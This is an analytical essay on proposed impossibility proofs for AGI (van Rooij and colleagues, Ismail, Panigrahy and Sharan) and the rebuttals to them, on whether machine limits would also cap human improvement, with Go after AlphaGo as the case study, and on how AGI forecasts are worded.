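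Their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, gives an imaginary engineer idealised conditions. The engineer can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and what a human did in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a human might show in situation s. The engineer must find a program A, with a description no longer than a given limit, such that

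Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves as a human might. The fraction on the right is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the problem size n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like in each situation. Random choice then succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 6% of the time might be good enough. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt either, so an impossibility result would be very strong because the requirements are so low.

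To prove intractability, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A sampler produces strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means an efficient solution would give efficient solutions to every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no efficient solution.

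Encryption illustrates the difficulty. If each label is one bit of the string after encryption with a secret key, a short program containing the key predicts every label, but the labels look random to anyone without the key.

The proof connects the two problems as follows:

1. Suppose some efficient method solved AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour.
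3. Test the program it finds on new examples. If the program is right 51% of the time, 40,000 examples are enough to distinguish it reliably from a coin toss.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect short program exists. If repeated attempts never produce one that does, no such program exists.

An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently too. If the common belief about NP-hard problems is right, no such method exists.

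### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but any distribution that an efficient program can sample in the proof. A method's failure on encrypted strings does not show that it would fail to learn from human behaviour.

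Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. For example, chess players make legal moves. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling a logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles. Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is NP-hard in general, but it is easy for formulas that combine at most two variables at a time.

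To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "labels in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, even though neural networks have learned to do it.

A defender could object that intractability is about how difficulty grows with input size, and ImageNet has a fixed size. Guerzhoy's second example, telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, avoids this objection. The task is easy for images of any size, yet the same substitution would "prove" it intractable. The objection would also weaken the original claim, because the situations people face in a lifetime are limited in size too.

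Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since the engineer in their proof has better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in others. It is harder for a method to learn from every distribution than to learn only from people.

One possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as encryption. People can carry out algorithms, so their behaviour might include the outputs of one that no learner could reconstruct. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and the algorithm may become easy to learn if the training data include the written steps. The data may also contain computer code for the same algorithms. If the data omit the written steps, the task may become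 impossible for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of human thought, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random pad.

A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into a learning system's design. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because their design assumes that nearby pixels are related. Some other design may suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy does not claim that one exists, and says that he has not proved AGI achievable.

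Van Rooij and colleagues come closest to answering the main objection by pointing to a limit on D. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and a post by van Rooij stress that an efficient program must be able to sample D, so D is not completely arbitrary. He replies that this condition still allows distributions full of strings that no person would produce. Reporting on a talk by van Rooij, the website Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more cautious version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That version leaves open whether suitable assumptions would make the task manageable. Guerzhoy's objection therefore stands, and the proof does not establish the claim about human cognition.

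### Resembling people and matching their scores

Even a sound version of the theorem would not refute the best-human definition, because AI-by-Learning requires behaviour that resembles a human's, which is different from both optimal and best-human performance. Suppose a chess program always finds a winning move that no person would consider. It fails AI-by-Learning because its moves are not in B_s, yet it can beat the world champion. A program that imitates an average club player passes AI-by-Learning but cannot beat the champion.

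The theorem also covers only one way of building a system. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, without examples of human play. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard because a perfect short program, even if one exists, is hard to find. The argument therefore concerns whether engineers can obtain a suitable program, not whether one is possible.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) likewise classifies van Rooij and colleagues' argument as one about learning. He sorts arguments against language models by whether they claim that human-level language is uncomputable, computable but intractable, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computational process at all. He finds that a surprising number of other arguments also belong in the learning group.

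Guerzhoy also asks how humans could exist if producing human-level language were intractable for any physical process, since a physical process on Earth produced people. So either the usual belief that NP-hard problems are intractable is wrong, or the appearance of people was exponentially unlikely. He finds the first easier to accept.

This dilemma is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues than against someone who says that no physical process could produce a human-level mind. Evolution did not work by learning from recorded human behaviour, so its success does not show that their engineer could succeed. It also took billions of years and happened on a single planet, while NP-hardness describes how the work grows as problems get larger. Evolution still shows that at least one physical process can produce human abilities without solving AI-by-Learning.

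### Ismail's centipede game

Mehmet Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, compares a machine with a human opponent. He defines superhuman AGI as *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* does. The experts' condition is that they never judge the machine's strategy to be below average. In the games, two players can see everything that has happened so far. One player outperforms the other by getting a higher expected payoff when they play repeatedly and swap roles.

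Besides the existence of such a machine, Ismail assumes that:

- the human can read the machine's source code and so knows its strategy
- the human always chooses the strategy with the highest payoff against it
- the machine cannot copy or predict the human's mind

He argues that these assumptions lead to a contradiction in the centipede game. Two players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop, and the total payoff grows as the game goes on. The following payoffs are for a ten-decision game and fit the limits he uses in the proof. Player 1 makes the odd-numbered decisions and Player 2 the even-numbered ones.

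| When the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at decision 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at decision 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1 stops at decision 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops at decision 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Player 1 stops at decision 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 2 stops at decision 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Player 1 stops at decision 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Player 2 stops at decision 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Nobody stops | 12 | 10 |

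At decision 10, Player 2 gets 11 by stopping and 10 by continuing, so Player 2 should stop. Player 1 can foresee this and should stop at decision 9 to get 10 instead of 9. The same reasoning works back to decision 1, where Player 1 should stop and take 2. But in experiments with long games of this kind, most people continue at their first chance and earn much more as a result.

Ismail first shows that the machine must often continue too. If it stopped at decision 1 more than 75% of the time, it would earn less than experts consider average. He then says that a human who knows the machine's strategy and chooses the best reply will always earn more than the machine. For example, if the machine is Player 2 and plans to stop at decision 8, the human stops at decision 7 and gets 8 to the machine's 6. If the machine is Player 1 and plans to stop at decision 9, the human stops at decision 8 and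 gets 9 to the machine's 7.

### Where Ismail's proof fails

The second step of the proof fails if the machine chooses at random when to stop, as Ismail allows. Suppose that as Player 2 the machine plans to stop at decision 8 with probability 0.6 and at decision 10 with probability 0.4. The human knows these probabilities but not what the machine will do in a particular game. Stopping at decision 7 guarantees the human 8. Waiting until decision 9 is worth slightly more:

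0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2

No other plan does better, so the human waits. The machine then earns

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6

When the machine is Player 1, it can plan to stop at decision 7 with probability 0.6 and at decision 9 with probability 0.4. The human's best reply is to stop at decision 8, which earns the human 7.2 and the machine 7.6. Over the two games, the machine gets 16.2 and the human 15.4. The human loses despite having read the machine's strategy and replied as well as possible. The machine never stops at decision 1 in this example, so it also meets the condition in the first step.

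The mistake is to treat the best reply as one that beats the opponent. The two are the same in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But both players can gain in the centipede game, and the human here risks finishing behind the opponent for a higher expected payoff.

Ismail could change the assumption so that the human tries to finish ahead. But then the human would not need to read the machine's code. A player who always stops at the first chance gets 2 to 0 as Player 1. As Player 2, that player gets 3 to 1 whenever the opponent continues at decision 1. If the opponent stops there with probability q, the player's total lead over the two games is

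2 + 2(1 − 2q) = 4(1 − q)

This is positive unless the opponent always stops immediately. Any player who sometimes continues at decision 1 will therefore lose to one who always stops immediately, even though players who continue can earn several times as much when they play each other. Neither a machine nor a person can go unbeaten and also earn what people usually earn. The amended theorem would therefore show that two parts of the definition conflict in this game, not that machines are weaker than humans.

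Ismail recognises that his argument depends on which player can read the other's strategy. He says that a machine able to program and predict the human's mind might outperform the human in every game. If knowing an opponent's strategy is an advantage, a person whose strategy was readable would be at the same disadvantage as the machine. Ismail concludes from his theorem that governments should strictly regulate the digital copying of brains and that AI research should be widely accessible.

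The advantage also depends on the game. A perfect noughts and crosses player never loses, even if its opponent knows its whole strategy. In harder games, the theorem assumes a human far stronger than any real one, since finding the best reply to a chess program's strategy could take more calculation than any person can do. The theorem therefore compares the machine with an ideal reasoner, although its definition refers to a representative human.

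### Panigrahy and Sharan on accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a different idea, related to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. They consider systems that may answer a question or say "don't know", and they define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
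- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human can provably solve a particular problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

According to the theorem, no system can have all three properties. One of the paper's tasks is deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it finishes on every input.

Let A be a system that always finishes and does not use randomness. In the simple version of the proof, Panigrahy and Sharan adapt the self-referring program from the halting-problem proof. Their program, G, runs A to check whether G is well-behaved. G then runs for ever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A answers anything else. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "well-behaved", because G would then run for ever. G therefore stops, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can reach this conclusion by the same reasoning, but A cannot give it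 as an answer.

Nobody needs to trust A in this simple case, since anyone can run G and watch it stop. Trust is needed in the full version of the proof because its program accepts infinitely many inputs, and no one can try them all. The full version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. Each input consists of a program P and a supposed record, T, of A examining P. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A calling P well-behaved. If not, G stops. Otherwise, G runs P on the same input and puts the word "Not" in front of the result.

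G runs P only after A has certified it. If A is accurate, P will finish, and so will G. Suppose A certified G itself. Someone could then give G its own text and the record of that certification. G would have to return its own output with "Not" in front of it, which is impossible. It would keep calling itself forever, so A's certificate would be false. An accurate A therefore never certifies G.

### What trust adds

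Without trusting A, people can prove only that G is well-behaved if A is accurate. The theorem doesn't prevent A from proving this too. People who trust A add the premise that A is accurate, and so can conclude that G is well-behaved. A cannot use the same premise to certify G, because doing so would make the premise false.

Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to come from a proof, tests or both. If it comes only from tests, the human's conclusion about G is no more certain than the tests. A reader who requires a proof without unproved assumptions could therefore deny that the human has "provably" solved the problem. If A is accurate but nobody trusts it, the theorem does not apply, because people have no proof that G is well-behaved. If people trust A but it is inaccurate, they may reach a false conclusion about G.

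### Problems with time limits and other extensions

The idea also works for questions that a program could settle by brute force. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries A on whether it will stop within T steps. If A answers "no", the program stops at once. An accurate A therefore cannot answer "no" until almost T steps have passed. Someone who trusts A can give a short proof that the program will not stop within T steps. If T is 10^20 and a computer performs a billion steps a second, checking this by running the program would take about 3,200 years.

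They translate this result into the problem of finding a route through a very large network, where each point is a state of the program and the destination is a state in which the program has stopped. They treat planning similarly, with the program's steps as moves and stopping as the goal.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version about safety, in which A must decide whether programs ever enter a harmful state. They assume that A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. If A is also accurate and trusted, there is again a problem that people can solve and A cannot. They extend the result to other properties that satisfy the conditions of Rice's theorem, with a restriction on A's own behaviour.

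Allowing small errors does not remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that gives probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, they construct a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system always answers "don't know" when asked about it.

### Why another system may succeed

G is built from A, so it is a problem for A in particular. A second system, B, could accept that A is accurate and certify G. Engineers could also improve A so that it solves G, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that one could then build a new G from the improved version, which that version could not solve. Their proof shows that each accurate and trusted system has a problem it cannot solve, but it does not identify a single problem that no such system can solve.

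Their definition of human-level reasoning is also stricter than the best-human definition, because it applies to every individual problem. A chess program that beats everyone would still fail if it missed one checkmate that a person could prove. Panigrahy and Sharan note that strong chess programs still struggle with some positions that experts find fairly easy.

The best-human definition uses expected scores over a domain, so a system can miss one problem and still meet the definition. Suppose a test contains 1,000 programs, including the G built from A. If A classifies 950 correctly and the best human classifies 900, A meets the definition for this domain even though a person can solve G and A cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system limited by their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

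People face a similar limit. Suppose someone asks Ana, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "yes", she is wrong because she did not answer "no". If she says "no", she is wrong because she did. If she never makes false claims, she has to stay silent, which makes "no" the correct answer. Ben can give that answer if he trusts Ana to be accurate, but Ana cannot. This does not make Ben the better reasoner, because someone could ask him the same question about himself.

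Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a machine cannot prove, and that human minds therefore surpass all machines. A central objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly assume that the machine is accurate, and they do not claim that humans are better reasoners in general. A tester could turn their theorem into a domain where machines must score below people only by giving each machine the problem built from itself without asking people the equivalent question about themselves.

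## Whether an impossibility would also limit human improvement

Suppose someone proved that no system can match the best human in every domain. It would be natural to infer that there is some domain in which humans cannot improve, since people are finite physical systems too, and whatever stops every machine might also stop a person. This section tests that inference.

Most people can get better at most things by practising, so the claim is interesting only if it is about the best human performance. Here, humans improve in domain d when h(d), the expected score of the best human, rises. They may learn from machines beforehand but must perform without a machine's help, because otherwise the higher score might be due to the machine.

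The claim is false as it stands. It becomes true under three further assumptions, but even then the domain in which humans cannot improve may be as trivial as noughts and crosses.

### Three kinds of impossibility

In the table below, A stands for any possible machine, x for any possible present or future machine or person, and h(d) for today's human record.

| Kind | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
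| Joint impossibility | Every machine falls short of the best human in some domain, which may differ from machine to machine | For every A there is a d with p(A,d) < h(d) |
| Single-domain barrier | Every machine falls short of the best human in the same domain | There is a d with p(A,d) < h(d) for every A |
| Ceiling | In some domain, nothing can do better than today's best human | There is a d with p(x,d) ≤ h(d) for every x |

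A single-domain barrier is always a joint impossibility too, because no machine can then succeed in every domain. But a joint impossibility can exist without a single-domain barrier. For example, Panigrahy and Sharan showed that each accurate and trusted system has a problem it cannot solve, but a different system may be able to solve it.

Of the three, only a ceiling rules out human improvement. A joint impossibility and a single-domain barrier both compare machines with today's record and leave open whether a person could beat it. Suppose the best novelist scores 0.6 with a panel of judges, no machine can score more than 0.5, and some future novelist could score 0.7. Novel writing is then a single-domain barrier, and therefore also a joint impossibility, but not a ceiling. A ceiling doesn't imply either of the others, since machines may equal the best human in that domain.

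Human records can also stop improving for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. No amount of training is likely to let a person multiply two twenty-digit numbers in a millisecond, as a cheap computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues think that much of what people do badly is like this. They describe Magnus Carlsen as the pinnacle of human adaptation to chess, and argue that people cannot adapt at a high level to many tasks evolution did not prepare them for. If they are right, human chess may stop improving well below the level programs have already reached. That limit would come from the human brain, so it could be explained without any failure by machines.

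Some impossibility arguments apply to every finite system, including people. Such an argument contradicts itself if it concludes that no system can match the best human in a single domain d, because the best human in d is a finite system that scores h(d). It can consistently conclude that no system matches the best humans in every domain at once, because the best human in one domain may fall short in another. Every living person does fall short somewhere, since nobody is the world's best at chess, Go and medical diagnosis. Even so, human records have risen. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that the quality of those decisions had mostly improved steadily over four decades.

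### A counterexample with ten units of capacity

Suppose every system, human or machine, has 10 units of capacity to divide between Go and diagnosis. The units could stand for memory or years of practice. A system's score in each domain is the number of units it uses there. Ana holds the record in Go, where she has used most of her units, and Ben holds the record in diagnosis, where he has used most of his.

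| | Go | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 8 | 2 |
| Ben today | 2 | 8 |
| A machine that divides its capacity equally | 5 | 5 |
| Ana if she gives up diagnosis | 10 | 0 |
| Ben if he gives up Go | 0 | 10 |

A system would need 16 units to match both records, so no system can match both. Ana can still raise the Go record from 8 to 10, and Ben can do the same for diagnosis. Humans can therefore improve in every domain even though no system can match the best human in all of them, so the claim is false.

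The 10 units limit one person's breadth. Ana gains her last two points in Go by giving up what she knew about diagnosis. The human records do not reflect this loss, because they include only the best score in each domain, and Ben scores higher than Ana in diagnosis anyway.

Human improvement can even make the best-human definition impossible to meet. A system with 10 units can match two records as long as they add up to 10 or less. It could match records of 5 and 5 by dividing its units evenly, but if Ana and Ben both reached 10, it would need 20 units. A rise in a human record never makes the definition easier to meet, and often makes it harder.

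Neither record can go above 10 in this example, but the joint impossibility does not cause that ceiling. If every system had 12 units instead, still no system could match both records of 8, but each record could rise to 12.

Goldfeder and colleagues' finite-resources argument is similar to this example. They compare AI systems with living things, citing biologists who say that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Such a trade-off prevents any one organism or system from being best at everything, but a specialist can still get better, for example by giving up breadth.

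The example also depends on machines having the same capacity as people. A machine with 16 units could match both records. One simple way to use the extra units is to combine specialists, with one system passing each task to a component built for it.

The example becomes a single-domain barrier if machines earn only 0.7 points per unit while people still earn 1. A machine that spends all 10 units on Go then scores 7, below Ana's 8, and the same is true of diagnosis. People can still raise both records to 10.

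### When the inference is valid

The inference from machine failure to human stagnation works if all of the following hold:

1. AGI must exceed the best human in every domain on a finite list, and no machine can do so.
2. Whatever score a future human could reach in a domain, some machine could score at least as much.
3. Abilities combine without loss. Given one machine for each domain, a single machine could do as well as each of them in its own domain.

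To see why, suppose the list contained no ceiling. In every domain, something could then score above today's human record. If that something is a person, assumption 2 says that a machine could do at least as well. So for each domain d there is a possible machine A_d with

p(A_d, d) > h(d)

By assumption 3, a single machine A could do as well as all of these machines in their own domains:

p(A, d) ≥ p(A_d, d) > h(d) for every d

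This machine would exceed the best human everywhere, which contradicts assumption 1. The list must therefore contain a ceiling, and humans cannot improve there.

For example, suppose the human records in two domains are 0.6 and 0.8, and future people could reach 0.7 and 0.9. Assumption 2 implies that one machine could score at least 0.7 in the first domain and another could score at least 0.9 in the second. Assumption 3 implies that a single machine could do both, so exceeding both records is possible. Exceeding them can be impossible only if people could never improve on at least one of the records.

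The argument fails if an assumption is dropped. The capacity example is a counterexample without assumption 3, because a machine can score 10 in either domain but cannot exceed 8 in both. The inefficient machines become a counterexample without assumption 2 if each machine has 10 units for each domain instead of 10 in total. One machine can then score 7 in both domains, so assumption 3 holds. No machine can exceed a record of 8, but people can still raise both records to 10.

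If "match" replaces "exceed" in assumption 1, assumptions 2 and 3 rule out the impossibility that was supposed to limit humans. People have already reached today's records, so by assumption 2 some machine could match each of them, and by assumption 3 one machine could match them all. Under these two assumptions, the original claim about matching is therefore true only because its "if" condition can never be met.

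How plausible the assumptions are depends on the list. Assumption 3 is reasonable for separate, recognisable domains if the machine can have as much storage as it needs, but doubtful if its storage is fixed. Assumption 2 follows if a computer could reproduce whatever a human brain does. Whether it could is a central dispute between people who believe in AGI and people who think it impossible.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because it implies that at least one domain has a ceiling but doesn't identify which. If the list includes a single trivial game that the best human already plays perfectly, no machine can exceed the best human in every domain, and humans can't improve at that game either. The result would be more interesting for a list without any known ceilings. If someone proved that no machine could exceed the best human in every domain on such a list, then either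 some serious domain would have an unnoticed ceiling, or assumption 2 or 3 would be false.

### A ceiling in noughts and crosses

In noughts and crosses, if a draw is worth half a point, the best expected score against a perfect opponent is 0.5. Anyone can check this, because players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 different orders, many of which are rotations or reflections of one another. A patient child can learn never to lose. After that, neither practice nor a more powerful brain can improve the child's results against a perfect opponent, and a computer can do no better than match them.

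How much a player can still improve depends on the opponents. Two players who never lose can still win different numbers of games against people who make mistakes. If the first player opens in a corner, the opponent must take the centre to avoid a forced loss. If the first player opens in the centre, four of the eight possible replies are safe. Against opponents who choose their first reply at random, the corner opening therefore leads to a winning position seven times out of eight, compared with four times out of eight for the centre opening. A player who never loses but always opens in the centre cannot do better against perfect opponents, but can still improve against careless ones.

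### Human improvement in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. Before 2016, an observer could easily have mistaken the level of the best players for the highest possible, since professionals had centuries of study to draw on. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was very strong, but *Learning to Play* quotes the European champion Fan Hui, who wrote that when it appeared on the screen, many players thought someone had put the stone in the wrong place.

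Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured what happened to human play afterwards. They took more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice. This involved simulating 10,000 patterns of play per move, or 58 billion in all. The quality score for a human move was

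100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

The quality of human Go play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo and other superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players, so the rise does not merely reflect stronger newcomers replacing weaker veterans.

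They also looked at novel moves, meaning the first move in each game that departs from every earlier game in the data. In a statistical model that controlled for the player and the move number, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11. Novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than others before the new programs arrived, and about 0.09 points worse afterward. A gain of about half a point is small for one move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains can add up.

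Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of human moves were the same as KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the other 60% still showed a similar improvement.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of opening sequences are new by move 21 and nobody could have memorised the right reply to them all.
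- Players improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

Memorisation may still explain part of the gain, but these results suggest that players also learned ideas they could apply in new positions.

### What caused the improvement, and how far it goes

Access to programs that people could study seems to have improved human play more than AlphaGo's victory did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little change immediately after AlphaGo's debut and a clear improvement once open-source programs and analysis tools became available. Bilalić and colleagues describe two other studies that support this. In one, the quality of moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year after a free program was released in early 2017, and the gain levelled off at about two points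 in less than two years. In the other, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The army comparison is particularly useful because it helps to separate the effect of the programs from other changes in professional Go at the time.

The evidence has limits. KataGo is stronger than human players but not perfect, so its estimates show how close human moves come to its own judgement, not to perfect play. The gains are also concentrated early in the game, and *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* found no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140. Shin and colleagues studied professionals in general, whereas h(d) depends only on the best player, so the improvement they found makes a rise in the record likely but does not prove it. Bilalić and colleagues studied a group closer to the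 best player, the top 20 chess players from 1985 to 2021. They found steady improvement, although the neural-network programs of the late 2010s had not yet had a significant effect on the best players.

Other measures of Go give a more mixed picture of when play changed and by how much. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "strategic tension", which is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another. In professional games it was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were getting stronger, and peaked between 2016 and 2019 before settling at a higher level than before. Human play may therefore have started to change some years before AlphaGo. But tension measures style, not skill, and it is even higher in beginners' games, because beginners fight constantly at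 close quarters. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined opening moves in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI had disrupted players' choices only modestly and briefly. Players may still have improved, since they can play better without changing how often they choose each opening.

Professional Go players had not reached the limit of the game by 2015, as machines have since shown, although 66 flat years in the record could have suggested that they had. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. A few months later, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11. Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A long plateau in human scores is therefore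 weak evidence of a ceiling. Establishing one requires showing that no possible player could do better, as a complete analysis does for noughts and crosses.

Cerioli and colleagues suggest that the limits of human working memory may keep people from ever reaching the highest level of Go. They think these limits may explain why neural-network programs still keep slightly more tension on the board than professionals do. If so, the best human play could stop improving while machines continued to improve.

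AlphaGo could not diagnose a disease or write a novel, so it came nowhere near meeting the best-human definition. But it shows that a system can fail in most domains and still raise a human record in one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats AlphaGo's 37th move as an example of knowledge that only machines had, and looks for more such knowledge that people could learn. Go does not directly test what happens in a domain where machines fall short, because machines are ahead there. But even if every machine must fall short somewhere, people could continue to learn from different machines in different domains.

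### Whether an impossibility proof proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also prove something false. Critics of impossibility proofs often object that the proofs rely on limits that humans share, such as finite resources or the need to learn from the past, even though humans have set the records. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, applies this objection to the no-free-lunch theorem. It argues that the theorem has not stopped people from using the regularities of the universe in research and development, so it should not stop machines either. Guerzhoy used the same kind of reasoning against van Rooij and colleagues, although his counterexample was a task that machines had learned, classifying photographs, rather than a human achievement.

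The objection suggests a simple test, which is to replace "machine" with "human" throughout the proof. If every step still holds, the proof applies to people as well. What follows depends on the kind of impossibility:

- For a single-domain barrier, the new conclusion is that no human can match the best human in that domain. This is false by definition, so the original proof must contain a mistake.
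- For a joint impossibility, the new conclusion is that no human can match the best human in every domain. This is very plausibly true, so the objection does no damage.

The capacity example passes the test because it applies equally to people and machines, and it correctly implies that Ana cannot match both records.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) considers this objection to its argument about language models, which relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that if a consistent system of rules is powerful enough for arithmetic and a computer could apply it, the system can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The paper largely accepts the objection. If human mathematical reasoning works like such a system, it has the same limit, and the paper takes this as a sign of how general the theorem is. This reply is reasonable, but a limit that applies equally to people gives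 no reason to expect machines to do worse.

Incompleteness does not imply that people will stop improving either. Mathematicians who find a statement that their rules cannot settle can adopt a stronger set of rules that settles it. The stronger set leaves other statements unsettled, and mathematicians can repeat the process. Similarly, no single system in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem solves everything, but engineers can always build a better one, so the theorem does not limit how far systems can improve.

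A defender of a single-domain barrier can also reply that people and machines face the same kind of limit, but at different levels. For example, both have finite energy, but a computer may need a thousand times as much as a brain for the same work. The test then fails at the step that mentions the computer's energy use, so the proof does not prove too much. However, this reply depends on how efficient computers are, which better hardware could change.

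### The reply that humans are not computable

Some who argue that AGI is impossible answer the objection by denying that the limit applies to humans. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human mind is not computable because nobody can model it mathematically. On their view, engineers need such a model to program intelligence, but people are intelligent without a model of their own brains. Replacing "machine" with "human" in their argument therefore makes one of its premises false.

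They add that intelligent behaviour requires the whole human system to function, because illness or intoxication that disturbs only part of it impairs the mind. Such impairment shows that people need those parts, but not that every intelligent system does, just as a petrol car needs a fuel pump but an electric car doesn't.

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, their argument limits machines but gives no reason to think that humans have stopped improving. They reject assumption 2, that machines could do whatever future humans could. Without that assumption, people may still be able to beat a record that no machine can match. For example, machines might never match the best human negotiators in open-ended conversation, even as those negotiators continued to get better.

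It is therefore hard to infer a human limit from a machine limit. If the machine limit doesn't apply to people, the inference has no basis. If it does apply to them, the proof cannot establish a barrier in a single domain, and a joint impossibility restricts only how many records one person or machine can match. The remaining option is to argue that performance in a domain has a ceiling, which requires evidence about that domain.

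Lucas and Penrose's older argument uses Gödel's theorem to exempt people from the limits of machines. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) sets out a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a single machine captures all of a person's mathematical ability, and let S be the system of rules that it uses.
2. The person understands S and trusts it not to prove false statements.
3. Gödel's method produces a statement G that is true if S is trustworthy in this sense, but that S cannot prove.
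4. The person concludes that G is true. The machine cannot, so it did not capture all of the person's ability after all.

Defenders of the view that the mind is a machine have several replies. People make mistakes in mathematics, so a system that captured all their reasoning would not be fully trustworthy. A machine could also imitate the person's extra step by repeatedly adding the assumption that its earlier rules are consistent. Finally, knowing that G is true *if* S is trustworthy does not establish G unless the person can justify trusting S. The last reply is probably the most damaging, because step 2 assumes what the person would have to show.

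If the argument succeeded, then for any given machine, an ideal human reasoner could come to know some mathematical truth that the machine could never prove. Human mathematicians would then have more room for improvement than any fixed program, and machines would fail to match them for that reason. So even a successful argument would not support the claim that humans cannot improve.

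## Using the definitions in forecasts and on current systems

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on its definition as much as proofs that it is impossible do. The dates that forecasters gave or published in 2026 range from about 2027 to 2098. They differ partly because of how the question was worded, and partly because of who answered it, what evidence they had and what they assumed.

Comparing the dates forecast for stricter and looser definitions helps to separate these causes. Any machine that meets a stricter definition also meets a looser one, so a consistent forecaster cannot give the looser one a later date. When the stricter definition has the earlier date, its requirements cannot explain the difference.

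### The wording of six forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

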